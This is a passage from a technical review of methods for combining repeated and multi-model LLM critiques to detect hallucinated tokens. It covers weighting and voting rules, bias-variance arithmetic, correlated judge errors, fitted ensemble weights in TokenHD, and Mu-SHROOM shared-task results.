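Much of the difference comes from one run, whose score of −50 has a ninth of the weight in the plain mean but only 4% under the reciprocal-rank rule. That score was almost an outlier itself. Without it, the plain mean would be −7.9 and the weighted score −6.8. Taking the median would be simpler and could also have limited the effect of the extreme runs. The median of all ten original scores is −8.5.

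Junczys-Dowmunt favours the milder runs because language models often report translation errors that don't exist. Taking only the mildest run would ignore real errors that the model finds in some runs but not others. Combining ten runs also produces more distinct scores than a single run, so fewer translations tie.

On the 2024 test sets, the weighted scores had an average correlation of 0.728 with human scores, compared with 0.716 to 0.723 for the single runs listed. The method ranked first among the metrics compared, just ahead of MetricX-24 at 0.725. On the 2023 test sets, under the same scoring rules, the weighted scores reached 0.760, compared with 0.752 for the best single run.

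The gains were mainly in comparing translations of individual segments. For English to German, the segment-level result rose to 0.550, compared with 0.541 for the best single run. When the metric compared whole translation systems, some single runs did better than the weighted scores in every language pair. This makes sense because a system's score already averages over many segments.

Junczys-Dowmunt reports that reciprocal-rank weighting consistently beat other ways of combining runs, but gives no correlations for the other methods. Readers therefore can't tell from the published figures how much of the gain came from the weights and how much from using ten runs.

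The rule was designed for numerical scores, but it also works on hard labels if 0 counts as the milder verdict. "1978" would keep its score of 1. "Opened in" and "free to enter" would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, and "40 rooms" from 0.20 to 0.09. With a threshold of 0.5, a word would need flags from four critiques out of five instead of three. This would help with a critic that flags too much, but the critics that Min and colleagues tested on mathematics mostly missed errors, and the rule would make them miss more.

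### Choosing one whole critique

Voting on each token ignores which words the critic flagged together. Lyu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection*, keep each annotation intact. A model annotates the same translation many times, and a program selects the annotation most similar, on average, to the others.

With F1 as the measure of similarity, this method would choose run 1 for the museum answer.

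| Run | Average F1 with the other four runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.34 |

Run 1 flags "free to enter", which the majority vote lost, and doesn't flag "40 rooms". It also flags "opened in" unnecessarily. Its F1 against the correct labels is 0.80, twice that of the majority vote, though run 5 matched the labels exactly. The choice of run depends on which spans are flagged together in the same critique, so a different set of critiques with the same soft scores could lead to a different choice.

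Lyu and colleagues tested the method with four models from 2024, using up to 256 annotations per translation. They compared it with choosing the annotation to which the model assigned the highest probability, and with choosing the most frequent one. The latter is a vote on whole annotations, which would be useless for the museum answer because all five critiques differ.

The best version measured similarity with a softened F1, which gives partial credit where ordinary F1 would give zero. With 256 annotations, it improved the softened F1 against human marks for all four models. For Llama 3.3 70B, the score was 0.932, compared with 0.922 for the most frequent annotation. Ordinary F1 gave mixed results:

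| Model | Most frequent annotation | Most similar annotation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.534 | 0.513 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.571 | 0.553 |
| Phi-4 | 0.545 | 0.558 |
| Mistral Large | 0.467 | 0.494 |

Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the softened measure favours their method, which uses the same measure to choose an annotation. The ordinary F1 results are a useful check, and they show no consistent benefit. The researchers also did not compare their method with token-by-token averaging, so it remains unclear which marks spans better.

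More annotations eventually stopped helping. Increasing the number from 256 to 1,024 raised Llama 3.3's softened F1 only from 0.932 to 0.934.

### Keeping the score instead of the verdict

A threshold discards the difference between a span flagged in two of five critiques and one flagged in none. There is good evidence from other judging tasks that such differences are worth keeping.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had four language models judge which of two responses was better. In one version, the judge scored each response from 1 to 9. Instead of taking the judge's most likely score, as is usual, they averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. In 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and sets of questions, the mean agreed with human preferences more often than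 the most likely verdict did.

Their illustration uses a scale from 1 to 5. The judge's most likely score is 5 for both responses, which makes them look equal, but the mean scores of 3.84 and 3.31 show that it prefers the first.

Such ties account for most of the improvement. When GPT-4o scored responses without reasoning first, using the mean instead of the most likely score raised its accuracy on RewardBench, a set of response pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0%. The most likely scores were tied for 17% of the pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. The mean was right on 72% of those pairs, a gain of 22 points, which adds about 3.7 of the 4 points overall. Rounding the mean to the nearest whole score lowered accuracy to 85.2%.

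This result supports keeping soft scores, but it doesn't show that averaging makes hard labels more accurate. With only two possible labels, choosing the most likely verdict gives the same label as cutting the average at 0.5. The extra information helps only if someone uses the score itself, for example to rank words for a human checker. "Free to enter" would then come before "40 rooms", although both have a hard label of 0. Soft scores can also be training targets, and Min and colleagues train their detectors on them without applying a threshold first.

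Wang and colleagues read the judge's score probabilities from a single run, which takes less compute than repeating the critique. This works less well when the judge reasons before scoring. With reasoning, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores on RewardBench fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1, because the written reasoning had largely determined the score before the judge gave it.

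A critic that reasons before quoting would probably behave the same way. Its probabilities at the end of one run would reflect only the line of reasoning it took, whereas repeating the whole critique would include others. Wang and colleagues did not test averages over many reasoned runs.

Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) study repeated runs of judges that reason in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*. They note that a majority vote treats a narrow split like a strong consensus, and that common voting rules behave inconsistently when the judge can call a tie. Their method uses the full pattern of votes, including the size of the lead and the share of runs that did not end in a tie.

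Another option is to give no verdict when the runs are split. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares ways of combining a judge's scores across reworded versions of the same prompt, so the scores vary with wording as well as between runs. The table shows the correlation with human scores on three datasets.

| Rule | Upheld | Topical-Chat | LLM-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common score | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
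| Average score | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Most common score, only if more than half agree | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| The same, with the average used for all other cases | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The average beats the most common score on every dataset. Requiring more than half of the scores to agree looks even better, but that rule leaves out the cases where the scores disagreed most, which are probably the hardest. When the average is used for those cases, the combined method does worse than the plain average on two of the three datasets. Much of the apparent gain may therefore come from scoring fewer difficult cases.

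A similar rule for tokens might leave those scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 unlabeled. In the museum answer, every remaining label would be correct, but the critic's user would get no verdict on whether the museum is free to enter.

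## What repetition cannot correct, and what several critics add

In the museum example, "free to enter", a real hallucination, got the same score over five critiques as the harmless words "opened in". If the critic's long-run rate of flagging is 40% for both phrases, a thousand critiques would not separate them. Repetition reduces random variation between runs, but it does not correct a critic's tendency to flag harmless words or miss hallucinations.

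### When averaging makes labels more accurate

The argument for averaging has four premises:

1. The critiques are independent draws from the same critic.
2. As the number of critiques grows, their mean approaches the token's flag rate.
3. The flag rate is higher on hallucinated tokens than on supported ones.
4. The threshold lies between the two rates.

If these hold for every token, enough critiques will label the whole answer correctly.

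Separate requests with sampling turned on should give nearly independent critiques. As more are averaged, the mean approaches the flag rate, as long as the prompt, settings and model stay the same. If a provider replaces the model halfway through, the mean will fall between the old and new flag rates. Lost quotes lower the flag rate, and averaging more critiques doesn't correct this.

Whether a critic flags hallucinated tokens at a higher rate than correct ones depends on its ability. On Math-500, all four TokenHD critics did so on average, with recall well above their false-flag rate. But these averages can hide many exceptions. A critic that shares a misconception with the answering model may never flag the resulting error, and may regularly flag true statements that contradict the misconception.

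The usual threshold of 0.5 can also be too high. GPT-4.1 probably found at most about half of the hallucinated tokens in flawed Math-500 solutions, so many of those tokens must have had flag rates below 0.5.

Suppose a critic flags a hallucinated token in 30% of runs and a supported one in 2%. A majority vote over five critiques would catch the hallucinated token only 16% of the time. Requiring two flags out of five would catch it 47% of the time and wrongly flag the supported token 0.4% of the time. Requiring four flags out of 20 would raise the catch rate to 89% and lower the false-flag rate to 0.06%. Repetition can therefore recover errors that a critic usually misses, but only if the threshold is well below half of the critiques, and choosing that threshold requires labelled examples.

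### Bias and variance

Let *z* be a token's true label, 1 if it is hallucinated and 0 if not. The error of a soft score splits into two parts:

$$\bar{a} - z = (\bar{a} - p) + (p - z)$$

The first part is the distance between the soft score and the flag rate, and the second is the distance between the flag rate and the truth. Squaring the sum and taking the expected value produces a cross term, 2(*p* − *z*)E[*ā* − *p*]. This is zero because the expected soft score is *p*. What remains is

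$$E\left[(\bar{a} - z)^2\right] = (p - z)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{C}$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The number of critiques, *C*, appears only in the second term, so averaging more critiques reduces only the variance.

| Token | Squared bias | Expected squared error, 1 critique | 5 critiques | 20 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated, flag rate 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
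| Hallucinated, flag rate 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Supported, flag rate 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Extra critiques reduce the expected squared error in every row, but a majority vote can still make the hard labels worse. For the hallucinated token with a flag rate of 0.7, the chance of at least three flags in five runs is

$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

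A majority vote of five critiques catches the token with a flag rate of 0.7 in 84% of cases, up from 70% with one critique. For the token with a flag rate of 0.3, the chance falls from 30% to 16%. With 21 critiques, the chances are 97% and 3%. The second token's soft score settles near 0.3, which is closer to the truth than 0 is, but the threshold then rounds it down to 0.

A majority vote over repeated critiques catches more of the errors that are usually flagged and fewer of those that are usually missed, and these two effects can cancel out. Suppose a set of answers contains 100 hallucinated tokens, half with a flag rate of 0.7 and half with 0.3, and 900 supported tokens with a flag rate of 0.05. A single critique catches about 50 hallucinated tokens and wrongly flags about 45 supported ones. A majority of five still catches about 50 but wrongly flags only about one. F1 rises from 0.51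 to 0.66 because there are fewer false flags.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured both effects. Their judges decided whether a research report or a coding agent's work met a specific requirement. Majority voting improved reliability overall, with diminishing returns. But on 19.8% of the items, a single call was wrong more often than right. On those items, a single call was correct 10.5% of the time, and a majority vote of nine calls was never correct. That zero may partly reflect how the items were selected. If the researchers used the same nine calls to identify them, the majority had to be wrong on every one.

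### How much of the error comes from chance

Voting helps most when a critic's mistakes change from run to run. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had each judge choose the better of two responses several times at a temperature of 0.7, then measured the correlation between errors in different runs. On LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs, the correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for the Qwen3 models and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models.

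These correlations arise when a judge is nearly always right on some pairs and nearly always wrong on others; they don't mean that one run influenced another. In the statistical model that Yang and colleagues use, the correlation is the share of the variance in correctness that comes from differences between pairs. The rest comes from chance, and voting can remove only that part. Chance accounted for about 3% to 6% of the variance for the Qwen3 models and about 29% to 34% for the MiniMax models.

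Repeated voting did little for the smallest Qwen3 model, whose accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Predictions of repeated-vote accuracy on LLMBar were off by a median of 7.8 points when they ignored the correlation between votes, and by 0.8 points when they included it.

Repetition helps other judges more. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary experiment, taking three votes raised balanced accuracy by up to 2.5 points, and the majority beat the best single run for two of the three models. A critic that marks spans can vary in more ways than a judge with two options, so neither study shows how much of a critic's error is due to chance. Someone with labelled answers could estimate that share by comparing the two terms of the squared error.

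### A guarantee for repeated judges

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, prove that repeated judging can make errors exponentially rare. In their method, a model answers the same question several times and a judge checks each answer, with a majority vote over several calls if the judge is imperfect. If one call accepts a hallucinated answer with probability *q*, and *q* is below 0.5, the chance that a majority of *K* calls accepts it is at most

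$$e^{-2K\left(\frac{1}{2} - q\right)^2}$$

A critic accepts a hallucination when it fails to flag it, so *q* is 1 minus the flag rate. For a hallucinated token with a flag rate of 0.7, *q* is 0.3. The bound on the chance that a majority of calls misses this token is loose for small numbers of calls, at 67% for five calls when the true figure is 16%, but it falls to 1.8% for 50 calls. If the flag rate is 0.3, *q* is 0.7 and the guarantee doesn't apply. By the same mathematics, a majority of 50 calls then has at most a 1.8% chance of catching the error.

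The proof assumes that calls in separate conversations are independent, that the input is fixed, and that the rule for what counts as correct is unambiguous. Its *q* therefore describes a single task, and when many answers are checked, each has its own *q*. An average of 0.25 could mean that the judge accepts each hallucination a quarter of the time, which voting would largely fix. It could also mean that the judge always accepts a quarter of the hallucinations and never accepts the rest, in which case voting would change nothing.

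Rautenberg and Schippkus tested the method on three small tasks, such as finding the sixth word of a sentence. The answers came from a real model, Qwen3-4B, and the failure rates matched the theory. But the judges were simulated by a program that took the correct verdict and flipped it with a probability of 0.25, independently each time. These judges met the theory's assumptions by construction, so the experiment confirms the arithmetic of voting but doesn't show that real judges behave this way.

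### Why different models help

If one critic usually misses an error, a different model may find it. When *K* critics each produce *C* critiques and all count equally, the squared error becomes

$$(\bar{p} - z)^2 + \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{C}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the flag rate of critic *k* and *p̄* is the average of those rates. Adding models can therefore change the bias, but repeating one model can't. If one critic flags a hallucinated token 30% of the time and two others flag it 90% of the time, the average is 0.7, and enough critiques will put the token above the threshold. But if two critics flag it 90% of the time and three weaker critics flag it 10% of the time, the average is 0.42, and enough critiques will leave the token below the threshold.

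Models differ in how much they flag. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, October 2026) gave five judges the same prompt for detecting hallucinations in feedback to dental hygiene students. The judges had to flag any response that stated something invented or unsupported as fact. A small Granite model and a small Qwen model had each written 200 of the responses.

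| Judge | Granite responses flagged | Qwen responses flagged | Flags that no other judge shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3 of 16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% | 2 of 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% | 8 of 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% | 15 of 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% | 39 of 121 |

Flag rates ranged from 3.5% to 39%. Each judge scored each response once, so chance could explain some of the differences, but it is unlikely to explain sixfold to ninefold differences between judges on the same responses.

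No expert had checked the responses, so DeShong and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol found 39 problems that the others missed or raised 39 false alarms. A majority vote would discard all 39 either way. Granite-4.2-30B passed 79 responses that at least two other judges flagged, and it is also unclear whether it missed problems or the other judges raised false alarms.

### Equal and fitted weights in TokenHD

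Min and colleagues combine four critics in TokenHD so that the labels depend less on one model's abilities and preferences. They first average each critic's own critiques, then combine the resulting soft scores in one of two ways. The uniform ensemble gives every critic the same weight. The adaptive ensemble fits a weight *w<sub>k</sub>* for each critic on a small validation set, by minimising the average squared difference between the combined score and a reference score *s<sub>i</sub>*:

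$$\min_{w}\; E\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\bar{a}_{i,k}\right)^2\right] \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in a solution and *ā<sub>i,k</sub>* is the soft score that critic *k* gives token *i*.

Suppose there are only two critics, A and B, all labels are 0 or 1, and the solutions are equally long. Tokens on which the critics agree do not affect the fitted weights. The best weight for A is the share of disagreements in which A matches the reference. If A is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, its weight is 0.7.

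Min and colleagues compared the combined labels with those of the labeler models. The table gives F1 on solutions that contain errors.

| Critics | Equal weights | Fitted weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B, QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 60.21% | 78.16% | 17.95 points |
| QwQ-32B, GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 66.75% | 78.76% | 12.01 points |
| GPT-4.1, o4-mini | 69.97% | 78.77% | 8.80 points |

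Every combination flagged at most 0.02% of the tokens in correct solutions. With equal weights, adding each weaker critic lowered F1. With fitted weights, adding the two weaker critics to the stronger pair lowered the score only slightly.

The equal-weight results may be low partly because of the threshold. If each critic flags a given token in all of its runs or in none, a score above 0.5 requires three of four equally weighted critics to flag the token, since two would give exactly 0.5. With two critics, both must flag it. This is strict for critics that mostly miss errors and rarely flag correct solutions. A lower threshold might have closed part of the gap, but Min and colleagues report these ensembles only at 0.5.

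The loosest rule would be to flag a token whenever any critic flags it. Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested the equivalent rule for database queries written by language models. Their panels of up to six models accepted a query only if every member judged it correct, so one objection was enough to reject it. Larger panels accepted fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones, and panels of the same size performed very differently depending on their members. For mathematics, where false flags are rare, such a rule might find more errors than an equal-weight average, but Min and colleagues do not report testing it.

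### When o4-mini decides alone

In the four-critic ensemble, the weights are about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1, 0.09 for QwQ-32B and 0.01 for DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B. A token that o4-mini flags in every critique therefore passes the 0.5 threshold whatever the other critics flag, while a token it never flags can't pass, because the other three contribute at most 0.40.

More generally, o4-mini alone puts a token over the threshold when its soft score exceeds 0.5 / 0.60, or about 0.83. When its score is below (0.5 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 0.17, the other critics together cannot put the token over the threshold. The next table assumes five critiques from each critic.

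| Flags from o4-mini | Contribution | What the token still needs to pass 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 0.60 | Nothing |
| 4 of 5 | 0.48 | For example, 1 flag from GPT-4.1 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.36 | For example, 3 flags from GPT-4.1 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.24 | For example, 5 flags from GPT-4.1 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.12 | Nearly every possible flag from the other critics |
| 0 of 5 | 0.00 | It cannot pass |

The exact weight hardly affects the top and bottom rows. Min and colleagues report a 95% interval for o4-mini's weight of 0.52 to 0.65 on one set of problems and 0.53 to 0.64 on another. Throughout both ranges, o4-mini can pass a token alone, and the others can't pass one without it.

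The weighted ensemble's hard labels mostly follow o4-mini's, though GPT-4.1 determines the label in many of the cases where o4-mini is inconsistent. The other critics have more influence on the soft scores. A token that only GPT-4.1 flags gets a soft score of 0.30 instead of 0, and a detector trained on soft scores can learn from that difference.

It is hard to tell how much the other critics improve the hard labels. The ensemble's F1 of 78.16% is higher than o4-mini's alone on any of the four mathematics benchmarks, which ranged from 67.67% to 76.09%. But Min and colleagues give no figure for o4-mini alone on the solutions they used to compare the ensembles, so the difference could come from the other critics, from averaging several o4-mini critiques, or from easier solutions.

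### Errors that critics share

An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members make. A common measure of this problem is the correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always fail on the same items. With *n* judges and an average correlation of *ρ*, the votes carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

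If the correlation between judges is *ρ*, any number of them is equivalent to fewer than 1/*ρ* independent judges. At a correlation of 0.4, a hundred judges are equivalent to fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The judges classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the reference was the majority label of 100 people. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges, including newer models such as Claude Opus 5, that chose the better of two responses.

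| Panel | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 72.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 66% | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 92% | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 78% | 91.5% |

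In each panel the majority beat the average judge but often failed to beat the best judge. Kohli's panel was only 0.2 points ahead of its best member on the task in the table, and 6.5 and 2.5 points behind on two others. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority of 15 models answered 84.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These comparisons are a little unfair to panels, because nobody can identify the best model without labelled data.

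More accurate models seem to share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports this pattern, as well as higher correlations between models that share a developer or architecture. Among the newer models that Hossain and colleagues tested, choosing models from different developers did little to make errors more independent. The correlation on the main dataset averaged 0.42 between frontier models from different developers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Among the small open models, judges with different prompt styles shared errors as much as judges with the same style. The correlation between a frontier model and a small open model was only 0.07, so the mixed panel provided the most independent information. But its majority vote was less accurate than that of the three frontier models, because the small models were often wrong.

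A different kind of judge may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster judges. The language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study's data can't show whether the cause was similar training, overly literal reading, conventions that the instructions left unstated, or disagreement among the human raters.

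Kohli found that weighting the judges' votes better helped little. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94% accuracy on the task in the table, compared with the panel's 72%. Across the datasets, established weighting methods closed at most 11% of this kind of gap, even when they had access to the correct answers. Hossain and colleagues tried two methods that account for shared errors, and neither beat a simple majority vote on eight factuality datasets.

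Fitted weights may have looked so much better in TokenHD because its critics were less evenly matched than Kohli's judges. Kohli's judges had error rates between 28% and 36%, so there was little reason to favour one over another. The TokenHD critics had F1 scores between 44% and 71% on Math-500, and the fitted weights mainly reduce the influence of the weaker ones. This corrects a problem created by equal weighting and doesn't require the critics to make different errors. Min and colleagues do not report how often their critics miss the same errors, a figure that would show how much a second or third critic can add.

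### Weights depend on the reference labels

Fitted weights are higher for critics that agree more often with the reference labels, whether or not the labels are right. Suppose critics A and B disagree about 100 tokens, and A is right about 60 of them. With perfect labels, A would get a weight of 0.6. If the labels for 20 of those 60 tokens are wrong and match B instead, A's weight falls to 0.4. At a threshold of 0.5, the combined result then follows B wherever the two clearly disagree, even though A is more accurate.

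If TokenHD's labelers, GPT-5 and o3, both miss a certain kind of error, validation labels like theirs would lower the weight of a critic that finds it. Such labels could also raise the weights of o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which come from the same developer as the labelers and may mark errors in similar ways.

Min and colleagues fitted the weights separately on two sets of problems, and the results differed by less than 2%. They conclude that the weights reflect real differences in ability. The test does show that the weights don't depend much on which problems are sampled, but it can't reveal an error shared by the reference labels in both sets.

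Human labels would avoid the labelers' blind spots, but annotators often mark more than the error itself, as *Enoki* reports, so weights fitted to their labels would favour critics that quote too much. Annotators also miss errors. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026), people settled disagreements between language models and the original human labels on summaries, and they sided with the models in most cases. They could see the models' reasons and quoted spans, which may have swayed them.

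Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) prove in *Judging LLMs on a Simplex* that without reference labels, yes-or-no verdicts generally aren't enough to determine the true share of correct answers, however many judges or verdicts there are. The same verdicts could come from a strict judge of good answers or a lenient judge of bad ones. If a judge treats all models' answers alike and is more likely to approve correct ones, its verdicts can still be used to rank the models. Several critics could therefore show that one model hallucinates more than another, but measuring how much either one hallucinates would require some reliably labeled answers.

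## Testing soft scores against human labels and as training data

Researchers have tested soft scores by comparing them with the share of people who mark the same text as hallucinated, and by using them to train detectors.

### How Mu-SHROOM scores disagreement

Mu-SHROOM, a shared task at the SemEval workshop in 2025, asked teams to find hallucinations in answers in 14 languages. Several annotators marked each answer. A character's soft label is the share of annotators who marked it, and its hard label is 1 if more than half did. Huang and colleagues, whose systems had the best average rank, counted 43 competing teams. In July, Mickus (2026) announced a successor task, in *Second Call for Participation*, that extends span marking to models that process images as well as text.

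The organisers score hard labels by IoU and soft labels by Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings match. It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Only the order matters, so halving every soft score would not change the correlation.

Suppose ten people check the earlier answer, "The museum opened in 1978, has 40 rooms and is free to enter", in which the year and the free admission are hallucinated.

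| Words | People who marked them | Soft score from five critiques |
|---|---|---|
| "1978" | 10 of 10 | 1.0 |
| "free to enter" | 8 of 10 | 0.4 |
| "opened in" | 3 of 10 | 0.4 |
| "40 rooms" | 0 of 10 | 0.2 |
| All other words | 0 of 10 | 0.0 |

The soft scores have a correlation of 0.92 with the human shares when computed over words instead of characters. Individually, the five critiques score between 0 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.56. Thresholding the soft scores by majority vote flags only "1978" and lowers the correlation to 0.51, below the mean for a single critique.

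A system can't get a good correlation by flagging everything. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, list the scores of a baseline that does this, which average 0.34 for IoU but only about 0.02 for correlation.

They also list a baseline that flags nothing. It should get credit for IoU only when an answer has no majority-marked text, which, judging by its scores, was true of about 3% of the test answers. Mu-SHROOM is therefore a poor test of how often a critic flags clean answers. In Spanish, 13 of 152 answers had no majority-marked text, but the correlation scores suggest that only two had the same soft label throughout, so in at least 11 answers some people marked text that most did not.

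The instructions probably caused some of this disagreement. They defined a hallucination as unsupported content, then added that the answer is "more specific than it should be" given the context. Liu and Chen object that this addition describes excess detail rather than falsehood, and that people will disagree about how much detail is too much.

### Systems that combined several judgments

Liu and Chen designed their system to imitate a group of annotators. They prompted the same model 12 times, each time in a different role suggested by another model, and scored each token by the share of runs that marked it. The system's IoU ranked first in Hindi and in the top five in seven other languages.

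They conclude that it did better on soft labels than on hard ones. Their measure, the mean reciprocal rank, averages 1 for a first place, 1/2 for a second and so on. It was 0.34 for correlation and 0.26 for IoU. One extra first place among the 14 languages could produce most of that gap. Ranks also depend on the other teams, some of which may have put little effort into soft labels.

Hong, Markchom and colleagues (2025), in *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had GPT-4o check each answer five times against search results. Their best methods build on SelfCheckGPT, but they repeat the judgment instead of generating new answers. A program merges overlapping or adjacent quotes into one interval. In the simpler version, the interval's score is

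$$p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{characters of the interval quoted in run } k}{\text{length of the interval}}$$

In the museum example, the quotes "1978" and "opened in 1978" would merge into a 14-character interval. Two runs quoted all 14 characters and three quoted only the four digits, so the whole interval would score (2 × 14 + 3 × 4) / (5 × 14), or 0.57. It would pass the threshold of 0.5 and wrongly include "opened in". Averaging by token instead gives the year 1.0 and the words before it 0.4.

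Hikal and colleagues used four models. One extracted suspicious spans, and the other three each gave every span a probability of being hallucinated. The system averaged these probabilities and flagged spans at 0.7 or above. On the validation answers, a threshold of 0.5 produced too many false flags, while 0.8 missed subtle errors. The models generated these probabilities as confidence ratings, which may not match how often they would flag a span in repeated runs.

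The choice of extractor had a large effect on IoU. The average over 11 languages was 0.55 with Qwen 2.5 Max as the extractor and 0.62 with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Italian scores ranged from 0.48 with Qwen to 0.74 with GPT-4o. The other three models can reject a span but can't add one, so anything the extractor misses stays unflagged.

Huang and colleagues combined five systems that used different models and methods, and scored each span by the share of systems that flagged it. The table compares the teams' results, and its last row shows a method that resamples answers.

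| Team | Source of the soft label | Languages | Average IoU | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Five different systems | 14 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Hikal and colleagues, Gemini as extractor | Probabilities from three models | 11 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Liu and Chen | 12 runs in different roles | 14 | 0.57 | Not given |
| Hong and colleagues | Five runs | 14 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Vemula and Krishnamurthy | Disagreement among 20 new answers | 14 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

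Hikal and colleagues entered 11 languages, leaving out Spanish, Catalan and Chinese. On those 11, the combination by Huang and colleagues averages 0.63 for IoU and 0.65 for correlation.

The last row is weak evidence against resampling. Vemula and Krishnamurthy generated their answers with Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and gave it no evidence. They also set the temperature to 0.1, which suppresses the variation their method needs.

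Small differences in rank mean little. According to ODESIA's *Mu-SHROOM, the Multilingual Shared Task on Hallucinations and Related Observable Overgeneration Mistakes* (2025), the top three Spanish systems had IoU scores of 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51. Hong and colleagues came third and Liu and Chen fourth, both with 0.51.

### Comparing single and combined judgments

None of these teams compares one run with several runs of the same critic and prompt. The closest comparison is from Huang and colleagues, whose combined system had an average correlation of 0.64, compared with 0.61 for DeepSeek-R1, the best single system on this measure. Both had an average IoU of 0.61.

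The results change when the combination is compared with the best single system in each language. Its correlation was higher in ten languages, the same in three and lower only in Farsi. Its IoU was higher in three languages, the same in one and lower in ten. This is a demanding standard, since nobody knows in advance which system will be best. But Huang and colleagues show only their best combination, which may overstate the benefit of combining systems.

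A rougher comparison uses two teams' results for GPT-4o-mini on the English validation answers. With one critique per answer, Huang and colleagues got a correlation of 0.46 when they searched for evidence on the question and 0.48 when they searched on the answer's claims. Liu and Chen got 0.53 with 12 critiques, but their IoU was 0.43, lower than Huang and colleagues' 0.55 and 0.46.

Both comparisons suggest that combining judgments helps rank text by how many people would mark it, but doesn't reliably improve the yes-or-no labels. A single critique either marks text or doesn't, so it can't distinguish text that everyone would mark from text that a narrow majority would. However, the teams used different prompts and evidence, and the English validation set has only 50 answers.

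### Whether a critic should disagree with itself as people do

Running one critic 12 times is more like asking one person 12 times than asking 12 people once, because every run uses the same model and instructions, while people differ in knowledge and strictness.

Suppose an answer calls a museum "well loved", and the source contains nothing about its popularity. Half of the annotators might mark the phrase, and half might accept it as harmless. A critic working as intended could apply a fixed standard and flag the phrase in every run or in none. If the answer instead gave a wrong date for an obscure event, every annotator with a reference book would mark it, but a critic that has only partly learned the fact might flag it in only four runs out of ten.

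A vague sentence may also cause both kinds of disagreement, dividing people and leading a critic to different conclusions in different runs. This could explain some of the correlation in Mu-SHROOM, but the teams' results can't distinguish this from the simpler explanation that people and critics both tend to flag obvious errors.

Assigning roles might make repeated critiques more like critiques from a group of people. However, Liu and Chen leave measuring the effect of their roles to future work, and Hossain and colleagues found that changing the prompt style did little to make small models' errors more independent.

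Disagreement between human labelers can be worth keeping, and *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) describes a series of shared tasks on learning from it. The 2023 edition covered subjective judgments, such as whether a text is offensive, for which training on one combined label makes much less sense. Hallucination is less subjective. A museum either opened in 1978 or did not, so some of the human disagreement about the date is error.

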